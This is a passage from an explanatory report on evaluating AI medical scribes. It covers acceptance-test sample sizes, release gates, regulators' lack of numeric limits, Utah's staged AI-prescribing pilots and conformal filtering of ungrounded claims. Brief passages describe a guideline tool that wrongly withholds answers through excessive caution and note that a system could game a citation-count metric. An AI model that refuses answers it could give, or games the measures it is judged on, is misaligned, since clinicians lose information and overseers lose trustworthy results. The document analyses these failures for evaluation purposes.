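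Repeated runs help show whether an error is consistent. An error that appears in all five notes probably comes from the recording or the prompt, and a developer can look for the cause. An error that appears in only one of the five may be absent when the developer checks and then recur when the system is in use.

The hospital also has to count bad notes rather than consultations with at least one bad note. If each run had an independent 2% chance of a major error, five runs would produce at least one bad note in 9.6% of consultations, but a clinician who receives one draft faces a 2% risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises a published safety test for mixing units in this way. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported the number of prompts with a failure. Readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from that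 number.

### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a rule for deciding from a sample whether a product's error rate is below a limit. Suppose the hospital's limit is 2% of notes with a major error. It wants a scribe whose error rate is at or above that limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing.

The smallest such test allows no errors. The number of notes has to be large enough that 0.98ⁿ is below 0.05, which takes 149. If the hospital allows one error, it has to add the chance of finding exactly one:

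**0.98ⁿ + *n* × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05**

This takes 236 notes. The trial's scribe would fail either test, and the lower end of its interval is above 2%. Reviewers can reject a poor product quickly, because they can stop at the first error in a test that allows none. With a true rate of 6%, they would find the first error after about 17 notes on average.

Good products are the problem. A scribe with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, has a chance of 0.99¹⁴⁹ of getting through 149 notes without a major error, which is only about 22%. A larger test can allow more errors and still exclude products at the limit:

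| True rate | 149 notes, no errors | 236 notes, at most 1 | 970 notes, at most 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% pass | 67% pass | over 99% pass |
| 1% | 22% pass | 32% pass | 82% pass |
| 2% | 5% pass | 5% pass | 5% pass |

At the VeriFact pace, fully checking 149 notes takes about 180 hours and checking 970 takes about 1,200. The smaller test saves roughly 1,000 hours, but it would reject a scribe with a 1% rate nearly four times out of five. The hospital might then keep writing notes as it does now, possibly with more errors, or choose a worse product that passed by chance.

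A failed small test also creates pressure to try again. A scribe with a true rate of exactly 2% has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose the hospital plans to review 149 notes, finds one error, and decides to continue to 236 and accept the scribe if it finds no more errors. Each rule is valid alone, but together they let a scribe with a true rate of 2% pass 7.5% of the time. So before the review starts, the hospital should write down the number of notes, the number of errors allowed and any rule for extending the test.

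These calculations treat notes as independent. If 200 notes came from ten clinicians, with 20 notes each and a correlation of 0.05 between notes from the same clinician, they would give only about as much precision as 103 independent notes. Taking a few notes from each of many clinicians is better.

### Risky cases and separate rates

A simple random sample contains few of the consultations most likely to go wrong. If 10% of a hospital's consultations involve an interpreter, a sample of 200 would include about 20 of them. If the notes from two of those 20 had major errors, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 30%.

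The hospital can review more of these cases on purpose, as long as it corrects for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose that it draws 100 consultations with an interpreter and 100 without, and finds major errors in 9 and 3 of the notes. The raw total is again 12 of 200, but 6% would overestimate the scribe's rate in normal use. Each group has to count according to its share of all consultations:

**(0.10 × 9%) + (0.90 × 3%) = 3.6%**

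The rate for interpreted consultations now has an interval of about 5% to 16%, much narrower than before. But the overall rate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of 200 with the same rate. This is because the hospital has reviewed only 100 of the consultations that make up 90% of its work.

Each group needs its own error rate because a low overall rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one group. If a scribe made major errors in 20% of notes for a group with 5% of the consultations, and in 0.95% of the rest, its overall rate would be 1.9%, below the limit. Obvious ways to group consultations are by language, accent and specialty. Speech disorders should also be checked, since Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results, because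 among twenty groups one or two may look bad by chance.

Requiring every group to pass its own 2% test would usually be impractical. Even the smallest version of the test would take 745 notes across five groups, and a scribe with a true rate of 1% in every group would pass all five tests less than once in a thousand attempts. With 970 notes per group, that scribe would pass all five only about 37% of the time. A more realistic plan is to apply the strict test to the overall rate, review enough notes from each group to detect a large gap, and publish each group's count and interval. If a group has only 20 reviewed notes and none has a major error, its true rate could be as high as 14%, so the hospital has not shown that the scribe is safe for those patients.

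## Setting limits and deciding on release

An acceptance test compares a scribe's error rate with a limit. The examples above assumed a limit of 2%, but a hospital has to choose its own. It can set a fixed ceiling, require the scribe to do no worse than its own clinicians, or base the limit on an estimate of how much harm the errors will cause. The chosen limits become part of a *release gate*, a rule fixed in advance that states which measured results allow the hospital to use a system, and for what purposes.

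### A fixed ceiling

A ceiling is a single number, such as "no more than 10% of notes may contain a major error". Vendors know it before they bid, the hospital can use it to plan the size of its test, and nobody has to measure errors in the clinicians' own notes first.

Any specific limit on the error rate is hard to justify. In the AI Airlock programme, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, works through regulatory problems with the makers of real products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), some of its expert advisers thought that automated transcription should perhaps do better than 1 error in 100. Clinicians replied that nobody could guarantee their own transcription to be more than 99% accurate, and that the severity of an error often becomes clear only afterwards.

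A limit of "one in 100" also needs a unit, such as claims or notes. In the hypothetical trial, 1.5% of claims were ungrounded, which is close to that limit, but 30% of notes contained at least one ungrounded claim. The review standard matters as much as the unit, as the audit by Fox and colleagues showed. A contract that sets a limit should therefore include the reviewers' instructions and the severity scale.

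Test conditions can also decide whether a product meets a limit. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes results from Tortus AI, the company behind the GPT-4 experiments by Asgari and colleagues. The company's scribe had a precision of 0.998 in virtual testing and 0.989 in real use. If precision means the share of a note's content that the source supports, 0.2% of the content was unsupported in virtual testing and 1.1% in real use. The scribe would then have met a 1% limit before release and narrowly exceeded it afterwards.

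A ceiling also doesn't reflect how the text is used. The same 10% limit would apply to a draft that a doctor corrects within five minutes and to a letter that goes straight to a patient.

### No worse than human notes

Without the scribe, the hospital would rely on clinicians' notes, which also contain errors. If clinicians make a major error in 8% of notes, a 5% ceiling could keep out a scribe that would improve the records. The MHRA report favours this kind of comparison with current practice.

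However, the scribe and the clinicians make different kinds of errors, as they did in the comparison by Asgari and colleagues. A scribe could match the clinicians' total while omitting fewer details and inventing more, so the hospital should compare ungrounded claims and omissions separately.

A fair comparison is also hard to make because clinicians' notes contain first-hand knowledge that is not in the transcript. Clinicians who know they are in a study may also write more carefully than usual. If doctors correct the scribe's drafts in normal use, the relevant comparison is between the corrected draft and the note a doctor would have written alone.

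Suppose clinicians write their own notes for the trial's 200 consultations, and reviewers find a major error in 16 of the clinicians' notes and 12 of the scribe's. In three consultations, both notes have a major error. The scribe's error rate is 2 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Whether the scribe counts as "no worse" therefore depends on the margin the hospital allows. The scribe passes if the hospital accepts a rate up to 3 points higher but fails if it accepts only 2, so the hospital has to choose the margin before it sees the result.

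Some evaluators avoid choosing a margin by requiring only that the new system is not *significantly* worse. According to the MHRA case studies, NHS England applied this criterion to every quality measure when it tested a replacement for the language model in Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. Used alone, this rule is easier to pass with a weak test, because a small sample rarely shows a significant difference even when a real one exists. NHS England also expected significant improvements in groundedness and completeness, a clinical review with no safety concerns, and no increase in the assessed risk, so its full set of criteria is much harder to pass by luck.

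The comparison also carries over the faults of the baseline. A hospital with careless notes would accept a careless scribe.

### Expected harm

A limit based on harm starts from the number of patients that the errors could hurt:

**expected harm = outputs × major-error rate × share not caught × chance of harm**

Suppose a clinic drafts 50,000 notes a year, and 6% of them contain a major error, as in the trial. Suppose also that the doctors who check the drafts miss 20% of these errors, and that 5% of the missed errors harm a patient. The 20% and 5% are invented. The errors would then harm 50,000 × 0.06 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 30 patients a year. If nobody checked the drafts, they would harm 150.

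Unlike a ceiling, this method accounts for how people use the text. It also shows that halving the share of errors that doctors miss would help as much as halving the scribe's error rate.

This estimate is weak because its last two factors are uncertain. Studies differ on how many errors clinicians catch, and the chance that an uncorrected error harms a patient is mostly guesswork. If doctors miss between 10% and 60% of major errors, and between 1% and 10% of those cause harm, the estimate for this clinic ranges from 3 to 180 patients harmed.

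Multiplying averages can also hide the worst errors. Suppose that half of the clinic's 3,000 major errors are obvious and half are subtle:

| Type of error | Number | Missed | Harmful if missed | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,500 | 5% | 1% | About 1 |
| Subtle | 1,500 | 35% | 9% | About 47 |

The average share missed is still 20% and the average chance of harm is still 5%, but the total is 48 patients instead of 30. A plausible wrong dose is easy to overlook and dangerous, so the hospital should do the calculation separately for each type of error. It should also add a separate estimate for omissions, which the formula leaves out if reviewers counted only ungrounded claims.

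The unknown factors matter less when a hospital compares two scribes that the same doctors will use. If the doctors miss similar shares of both scribes' errors, and those errors are about equally dangerous, the ratio of their expected harms is the ratio of their major-error rates.

A hospital can also rearrange the formula to get a limit:

**limit for the major-error rate = tolerable harm ÷ (outputs × share not caught × chance of harm)**

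Suppose the clinic would tolerate 50 harmed patients per 50,000 notes. If doctors check every draft, the limit is 50 ÷ (50,000 × 0.20 × 0.05), or 10% of notes, but it falls to 2% if nobody checks. The formula doesn't determine whether 50 is acceptable. The clinic could reasonably choose that number by estimating the harm from its existing notes, which combines this method with the comparison to human work.

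### A sample release gate

The release gate in the table below uses that tolerance and sets separate limits for three kinds of error. The middle column is based on the assumption that checking notes a day after filing would prevent harm from only half of the major errors.

| Measure | Doctor checks every draft before filing | Doctor checks every note within a day | Hospital checks only a small sample |
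|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a major ungrounded claim | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| All ungrounded claims | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Notes with a major omission | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Confirmed error in a stop class | None | None | None |

The limits in the first row come from the formula, and the same limits apply to omissions in the third row. The percentages in the second row are a matter of judgement, and are meant to limit the work of correcting drafts, since even harmless errors take a doctor's time.

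Reviewers must use the same written standard throughout, and the hospital must decide beforehand how many notes to review. The scribe meets a percentage limit in the table only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below that limit.

The last rule prevents a system from passing a small test by luck. If the gate used the measured rate alone, a scribe that really made major errors in 15% of notes would have a 40% chance of meeting the 10% limit in a test of 20 notes. If the gate uses the upper end of the interval, no scribe can pass with only 20 notes, because the upper end is about 16% even when none of them has a major error.

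*Stop classes* are types of error so dangerous that a single confirmed case halts the release. They could include invented or wrongly denied allergies, wrong drugs or doses, another patient's details, and treatments recorded as given when the doctor had only discussed them. Two reviewers should confirm each case against the recording. The vendor then has to find the cause and fix it, and the hospital repeats the test on new consultations.

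Such a rule is less strict than it sounds. If a scribe makes a stop-class error in one note in 1,000, a test of 200 notes has only an 18% chance of finding one. A test of 970 notes has a 62% chance, so a vendor has a reason to ask for a small test. The percentage limits discourage this, since they are harder to meet with fewer notes.

Now suppose that none of the trial's 12 major errors is in a stop class, and the hospital wants doctors to check every draft. The results are:

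| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a major ungrounded claim | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% | 10% | Missed |
| All ungrounded claims | 1.5% | 1.1% to 2.1% | 3% | Met |
| Notes with a major omission | Not measured | – | 10% | Missed |
| Confirmed error in a stop class | 0 | – | None | Met |

The scribe fails the gate. Its measured rate of 6% is well below the 10% limit, but the interval extends to 10.2%, so the true rate could be above the limit. With 11 bad notes instead of 12, the upper end would have been 9.6% and the scribe would have met this limit. Reviewers also checked only what the notes contained, so the trial can't show that the scribe leaves out few important facts. The gate treats a missing measurement as a failure because otherwise a vendor could pass by not measuring its product's weak points.

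With any fixed limit, a single note can decide the outcome when the result is close to the boundary. In a test of 200 notes, a scribe with a true rate of 3% would meet the limit for major ungrounded claims about 98% of the time. The chance falls to a little under half at a true rate of 6%, and to about 2% at 10%. If the hospital expects a rate near 6%, it should plan a larger test from the start.

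If the scribe fails the release test, the hospital could keep it in a trial where doctors also write their own notes, or allow it only for groups of consultations where it passes a new test. The hospital should not raise the limit to 11% after seeing the result.

### What official bodies require

Official bodies mostly let hospitals and manufacturers set these numbers. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks health organisations to find out what evidence a supplier has on errors and omissions, including evidence from clinicians. The organisations must also appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a hazard log, make sure users review and approve every output, and audit the notes. The current version dates from 29 July 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*.

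The guidance tells organisations to define their own performance measures for accuracy. It gives 99.9% as an example target for a scribe's availability, but no example target for errors. Trial runs may last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet the other requirements during them.

NHS England also keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers, but a listing doesn't show that a product has passed an accuracy test. Suppliers certify themselves, and the central checks are "preliminary completion checks", according to Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site. Under NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, the local organisation still makes all assurance decisions.

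The MHRA has discussed numerical limits without setting any. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop suggested developers could agree on an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitor it afterwards. They placed clinical documentation in a "caution zone", where people should supervise the model closely. The 2026 programme report adds that a threshold should reflect clinical importance as well as statistical significance, and describes a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity. Neither report is formal policy. In the case studies, NHS England's team notes that the available guidance on planned changes to medical software has no acceptance thresholds for language models. The programme's third phase began in October 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

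In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers submit test results, including results for different patient groups, and describe how they will monitor performance. It sets no general limit on hallucination rates. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as a device, because US law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software from the definition.

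In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, local checks, monitoring and the reporting of safety problems. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The accuracy requirement was originally due to apply to these devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028. Under either date, it does not yet apply as of December 2026.

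| Body | What it asks for | Numerical error limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Supplier evidence, safety case, user review, audits | None |
| MHRA AI Airlock | No requirements; suggests thresholds set in advance | None |
| FDA, 2025 draft guidance | Test results and monitoring plans for medical devices | None |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Governance, local checks and monitoring (voluntary) | None |
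| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, declared to users | None |

This caution is reasonable because no single limit could suit both a discharge letter and an appointment reminder. But it leaves each hospital to justify its own limit, and two hospitals can reach opposite decisions about a product from the same evidence.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, with human review that loosens in stages. One pilot, which started in October 2026, allows an AI from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. It issues first prescriptions as well as refills. Only adults can use it, it does not cover severe acne, and the system can choose only from treatment pathways approved beforehand. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

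| Stage | Physician review | What a clean record would show |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before each prescription goes out | Error rate below about 3% |
| 500 patients | Afterwards, every day | Error rate below about 0.6% |
| Rest of the year | Afterwards, on a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three, with one prescription per patient. Finding no mistakes in 500 prescriptions would be good evidence that mistakes are uncommon, but a test of that size could easily miss a rare and serious one. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients.

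The first stage is unlikely to be free of errors if every disagreement counts as one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. At exactly 96% agreement, physicians would disagree about four times in 100 patients, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2%. Some disagreements will be over which of two acceptable creams to use, so the reviewers also need a severity scale.

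In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, the patient may already have used the treatment for a day before a physician reviews it, and in the third, most prescriptions get no review. The size of each stage limits how many patients a fault can reach before somebody can notice it, but the stages control release only if poor results prevent the move to the next one.

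Utah has published such a rule for Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions and hands the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The pilot moves to random monthly samples only after it meets both limits. As in the sample gate, the limit is stricter when human review is weaker.

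However, these are measured rates that don't account for chance. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 (1.6%), although the 95% interval would reach 4.0%. It could pass the second stage with nine disagreements in the next 1,000, with an interval that reaches 1.7%. If Utah compared the upper end of the interval with the first stage's 2% allowance, Legion would pass that stage only if there were no disagreements.

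An earlier pilot shows how staged release can keep a product under close review. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In a reply to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations during the first five months, and that the pilot remained in its first phase. That rate would fail Legion's test, but the other 9% of recommendations weren't necessarily dangerous, because a physician can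 also disagree with an AI that is too cautious.

A physician's agreement with the AI is a weaker standard than checking the AI's output against evidence. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it too readily, and both may be wrong. With an AI scribe, reviewers can compare each claim with the recording, so a hospital that copies Utah's stages should judge the scribe by confirmed errors instead of agreement.

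State permission also has limits. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the exemption lasts twelve months and is not an endorsement of Nolla's technology. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm from the AI's output. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

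### A software gate with published thresholds

Software teams often automate release gates, which every new version must pass before it replaces the old one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives the thresholds for one such gate, used for a marketing analytics chatbot that was still in internal testing.

| Measure | Release if | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without problems | At least 80% | Below 56% |
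| Context kept across several turns | At least 90% | Below 63% |
| Response time for the slowest 5% | Starts below 15 seconds | – |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers with cited evidence, where needed | At least 80% | Below 56% |

A version must meet all five limits to be released. The gate rejects it if any result falls below 70% of its target, and engineers examine anything in between. Over four weeks, the gate released 36 of 38 test runs and rejected the other two. Without the limit on evidence, it would have released those two as well, because they completed all their tasks but cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it.

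This is a good argument for using several limits, but the details would be too weak for medicine. Maiorano set the thresholds somewhat below what the chatbot already achieved, so they can detect a version that has become much worse but can't establish that the normal level is good enough. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to engineers instead of being rejected outright. Two of the released runs had only 13 test cases each, and a perfect result on 13 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%.

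The evidence measure also counts whether a citation is present, without checking that the cited source supports the answer. Maiorano acknowledges that a system could game this measure. When a language model reviewed 40 cases that the gate had passed, it rejected nine of them for faults including invented product features. Maiorano suggests a safety pass rate of at least 99% for healthcare, and a separate check of citation fidelity for legal work. To show a pass rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, a team would need about 300 safety tests without a failure, but the largest test set in the study had 133 cases of all kinds.

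### Systems built to pass the gate

A release gate gives developers another reason to improve a measured rate at the expense of whatever nobody measures. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from UK medical guidelines, shows how large the effect can be. Its developer, AutoMedica, designed it to withhold an answer when it can't find relevant information. The MHRA workshop report compares it with GPT-4o:

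| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Omissions | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

An omission is a case where the tool wrongly claimed to lack the information for an answer. Under a 5% limit on major hallucinations alone, SmartGuideline would pass and GPT-4o would fail. The same limit on omissions alone would reverse the results. The report attributes SmartGuideline's omissions to its extreme safeguards against hallucination. AutoMedica kept working on reducing omissions after the workshop, which suggests that it did not consider hallucinations the only measure that mattered.

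A clinician who gets no answer from SmartGuideline knows to look elsewhere, but one reading a clinical note that omits an allergy has no sign that anything is missing. The same limit on omissions could therefore be too strict for one product and too lenient for another.

The workshop participants preferred to combine numerical limits with clinical review, although some people conclude that expert judgement should replace the limits. Without limits, judgement is more easily swayed when a hospital has already paid for a product. Setting separate limits for ungrounded claims and omissions makes it harder to reduce one by allowing more of the other. Reviewers can also read a few complete notes without a checklist to find faults that nobody thought to measure.

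Every extra limit gives a good product another chance to fail by bad luck, as separate tests for each group of consultations do. To have an 80% chance of meeting three independent limits, a scribe needs about a 93% chance of meeting each one, so the hospital has to plan a larger test.

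## Withholding or correcting single outputs

A release gate determines whether a hospital uses a scribe at all. Even a scribe that passes will write some ungrounded claims, so an *output filter* checks each note before it enters the record. The filter scores how well the source supports each claim, then acts on the claims with low scores.

Abridge gives an example in which a patient says they have taken Prozac for about two years, then corrects this to Lexapro. The draft note names the wrong drug. A filter that detects the error has four options:

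| Action | What the doctor receives | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | A note with no antidepressant | The note now has an omission |
| Correct it | "Lexapro" | The correction may be wrong |
| Mark it | "Prozac", highlighted | The doctor may leave it in |
| Hold back the note | Nothing | The doctor has to write the note from memory |

### Abridge's detector and corrector

Abridge uses the first two options. Its detector, a language model that the company trained on more than 50,000 examples, rates each claim's support on the company's five-level scale and writes out its reasoning. A second system uses that reasoning, the transcript and the health record to decide whether to rewrite the claim, delete it or leave it unchanged. The clinician reviews the result.

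Abridge tested the detector on its own set of more than 10,000 realistic consultations, which included claims that Abridge had altered to be unsupported. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o caught 82%.

This is a vendor's result on a test it designed, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The 97% is also hard to interpret because Abridge gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the ungrounded ones. Grounded claims so outnumber ungrounded ones that, in the hypothetical trial, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real detections. The second system would have to recognise the false alarms, and Abridge doesn't report how often it does so or how often its rewrites are right. Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones, as BN and colleagues found with other detectors.

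### Choosing a threshold

A filter acts on claims that score below a threshold. If the threshold is too low, errors get through, and if it is too high, the filter removes sound claims. Default thresholds are unreliable. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on medical summaries at the usual threshold of 0.5. In five of seven tests, more than 15% of summaries still contained an unflagged hallucination.

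*Conformal risk control* is a way to choose the threshold from labelled data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for prediction systems in general. For a scribe, it works as follows:

1. Collect a *calibration set* of notes like those the filter will process, and have reviewers label every claim.
2. Run the filter's scoring model on the same claims.
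3. Choose a target, such as "at most 5% of notes still contain an ungrounded claim after filtering".
4. For each possible threshold, count the calibration notes that would still contain one.
5. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

**(notes that still contain an ungrounded claim + 1) ÷ (calibration notes + 1) ≤ target**

Suppose the hospital uses the trial's 200 notes as its calibration set. The counts below are invented, apart from the 60 notes with an ungrounded claim before filtering:

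| Threshold | Notes that still contain an ungrounded claim | Corrected rate | Grounded claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 30.3% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 24 | 12.4% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 0.85 | 9 | 5.0% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 3.0% | 20% |

The hospital would choose 0.85 and release only claims that score at least that high. At 0.80, exactly 5% of the calibration notes (10 of 200) fail, but the corrected rate is 11 ÷ 201, or about 5.5%, which is above the target.

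The correction assumes the next note will fail. If that note comes from the same mix of cases as the other 200, it is equally likely to be any one of the 201. A threshold that keeps failures to 5% of the 201 under this assumption therefore keeps the next note's chance of failure to at most 5%. The correction matters most for small sets. With 18 notes and no failures, it gives 1 ÷ 19, or 5.3%, so no threshold meets the 5% target and the filter can't release anything.

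The method also requires that raising the threshold never makes the measured error worse. The share of notes with an ungrounded claim meets this condition, because deleting claims can't add an ungrounded one. The ungrounded-fact rate fails it, because deleting grounded claims raises the rate. If a note has three grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, and the filter deletes the three grounded ones, the note's rate rises from 25% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the error can exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to measures that fail this condition, if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable.

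### What the guarantee covers

For new notes from the same mix of cases as the calibration set, the chance that a filtered note still contains an ungrounded claim is at most 5%, averaged over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A hospital has only one calibration set, which may by chance give the filter a failure rate above or below that average. With 200 notes and a 5% target, the filter's real long-run failure rate would usually be between 2% and 8%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that people can easily overlook that the guarantee's practical value depends on large calibration sets or repeated recalibration.

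A filter can also meet its target on average while working badly for one group. Suppose errors get through in 3% of ordinary consultations and 23% of those with an interpreter. If 10% of consultations have an interpreter, the overall rate is 5% and the filter meets its target. If that share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 9%, although neither the scribe nor the filter has changed. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) presents a method that enforces the guarantee separately for each group. This would address the poor performance in one group but requires enough labelled cases from every group.

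Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested thresholds on answers that differed from the calibration cases. When they set thresholds using claims from GPT-4 and applied them to another model's answers, the share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A hospital whose vendor replaces the scribe's language model should therefore expect to need a new calibration set.

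### Deleting claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this approach to the factual claims of language models. Their method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into claims, scores them, deletes those below the threshold and merges the rest. Their best score counted how often a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same question. This score measures the model's consistency, so a scribe would need one based on the transcript instead.

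They labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets. On biographies, deleting claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. One biography of a Romanian activist no longer mentioned his work as a historian or his political campaigns, and kept little more than his occupation, his region and the years of his birth and death. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

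Stricter targets can leave almost nothing. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers based on several rounds of document searches. With a 95% target, at least 95.8% of answers were fully supported in every test, but only 4% to 31% of claims survived. The method counts an empty answer as fully supported. Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) repeated the test with a system in which the language model decides for itself when to search again, and used the newer GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results from both studies at the 95% target:

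| Model and questions | Answers with any content left | Fully supported among those |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 95.6% |

More than a quarter of the answers in the first row contain an unsupported claim, despite the 95% target. Filtering still helped GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, where 65% of its unfiltered answers were fully supported.

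The small calibration sets probably made these losses worse. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the formula allows no failures, since even one gives 2 ÷ 31, or 6.5%, which is above the 5% limit. A single unsupported claim with a high score can therefore raise the threshold for every answer. A larger set would allow a few failures, but it wouldn't help if the score barely separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

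Another response is to give a weaker guarantee on difficult questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) varies the strength of this guarantee between medical questions so that about 70% of claims are kept. Readers get fuller answers, but they need to know which guarantee applies to each answer.

### Marking claims or holding back the output

Marking doubtful claims keeps the draft intact. Bedi and colleagues used conformal risk control to highlight doubtful sentences in five kinds of medical text. With a 15% target, their filter marked 8% to 24% of all sentences and caught 83% to 95% of hallucinated sentences. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents still contained an unmarked hallucination.

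The filter marked an average of 3.7 sentences per consultation note. About 4.4% of all sentences in the notes were hallucinated, so roughly seven in ten marks must have been false alarms. That may be acceptable if a doctor can check a sentence in seconds, but frequent false alarms could also lead doctors to ignore the marks.

In 75 reviews, three clinicians tried a system that marks possible hallucinations in summaries and points out important source sentences that the summaries may have left out. With those source sentences pointed out, the share of omissions that clinicians found or the system showed them rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in reviewing time. However, the clinicians edited marked and unmarked hallucinations at similar rates, so this small study gives no evidence that marking a false sentence makes a doctor more likely to fix it.

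Holding back whole outputs, known as *abstention*, is much less practical for long texts, because they are more likely to contain at least one low-scoring claim. To meet the same target, Bedi and colleagues would have had to reject 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without a hallucination. In the trial's example, if each claim independently had a 12% chance of scoring below the threshold, 98% of notes with 30 claims would contain at least one such claim, and doctors would have to write those notes themselves.

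Withholding outputs is more practical when they are short and a specialist can easily replace them. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) selects which AI-written chest X-ray reports to pass to doctors and limits the average share of unacceptable reports among those it selects. That share is closer to what a doctor needs than a rate that counts empty outputs as successes. But the study counted a report as acceptable if it matched the radiologist's on at least 12 of 14 findings, so a selected report could still be wrong about two.

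The choice of score also matters for abstention. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that final agreement among several models was no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect medical answers, which suggests that agreement alone is not a safe basis for releasing an answer.

### A labour-law system

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, apply conformal risk control to questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act. In their research prototype, one AI agent argues for the worker and another for the employer, and both can cite only passages that the system has already retrieved. Each claim gets a trust score with four weighted parts:

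- whether the cited passages exist in the retrieved evidence (35%)
- whether the quotations match the statute word for word (25%)
- how directly the search led to the passages (20%)
- the model's own confidence (20%)

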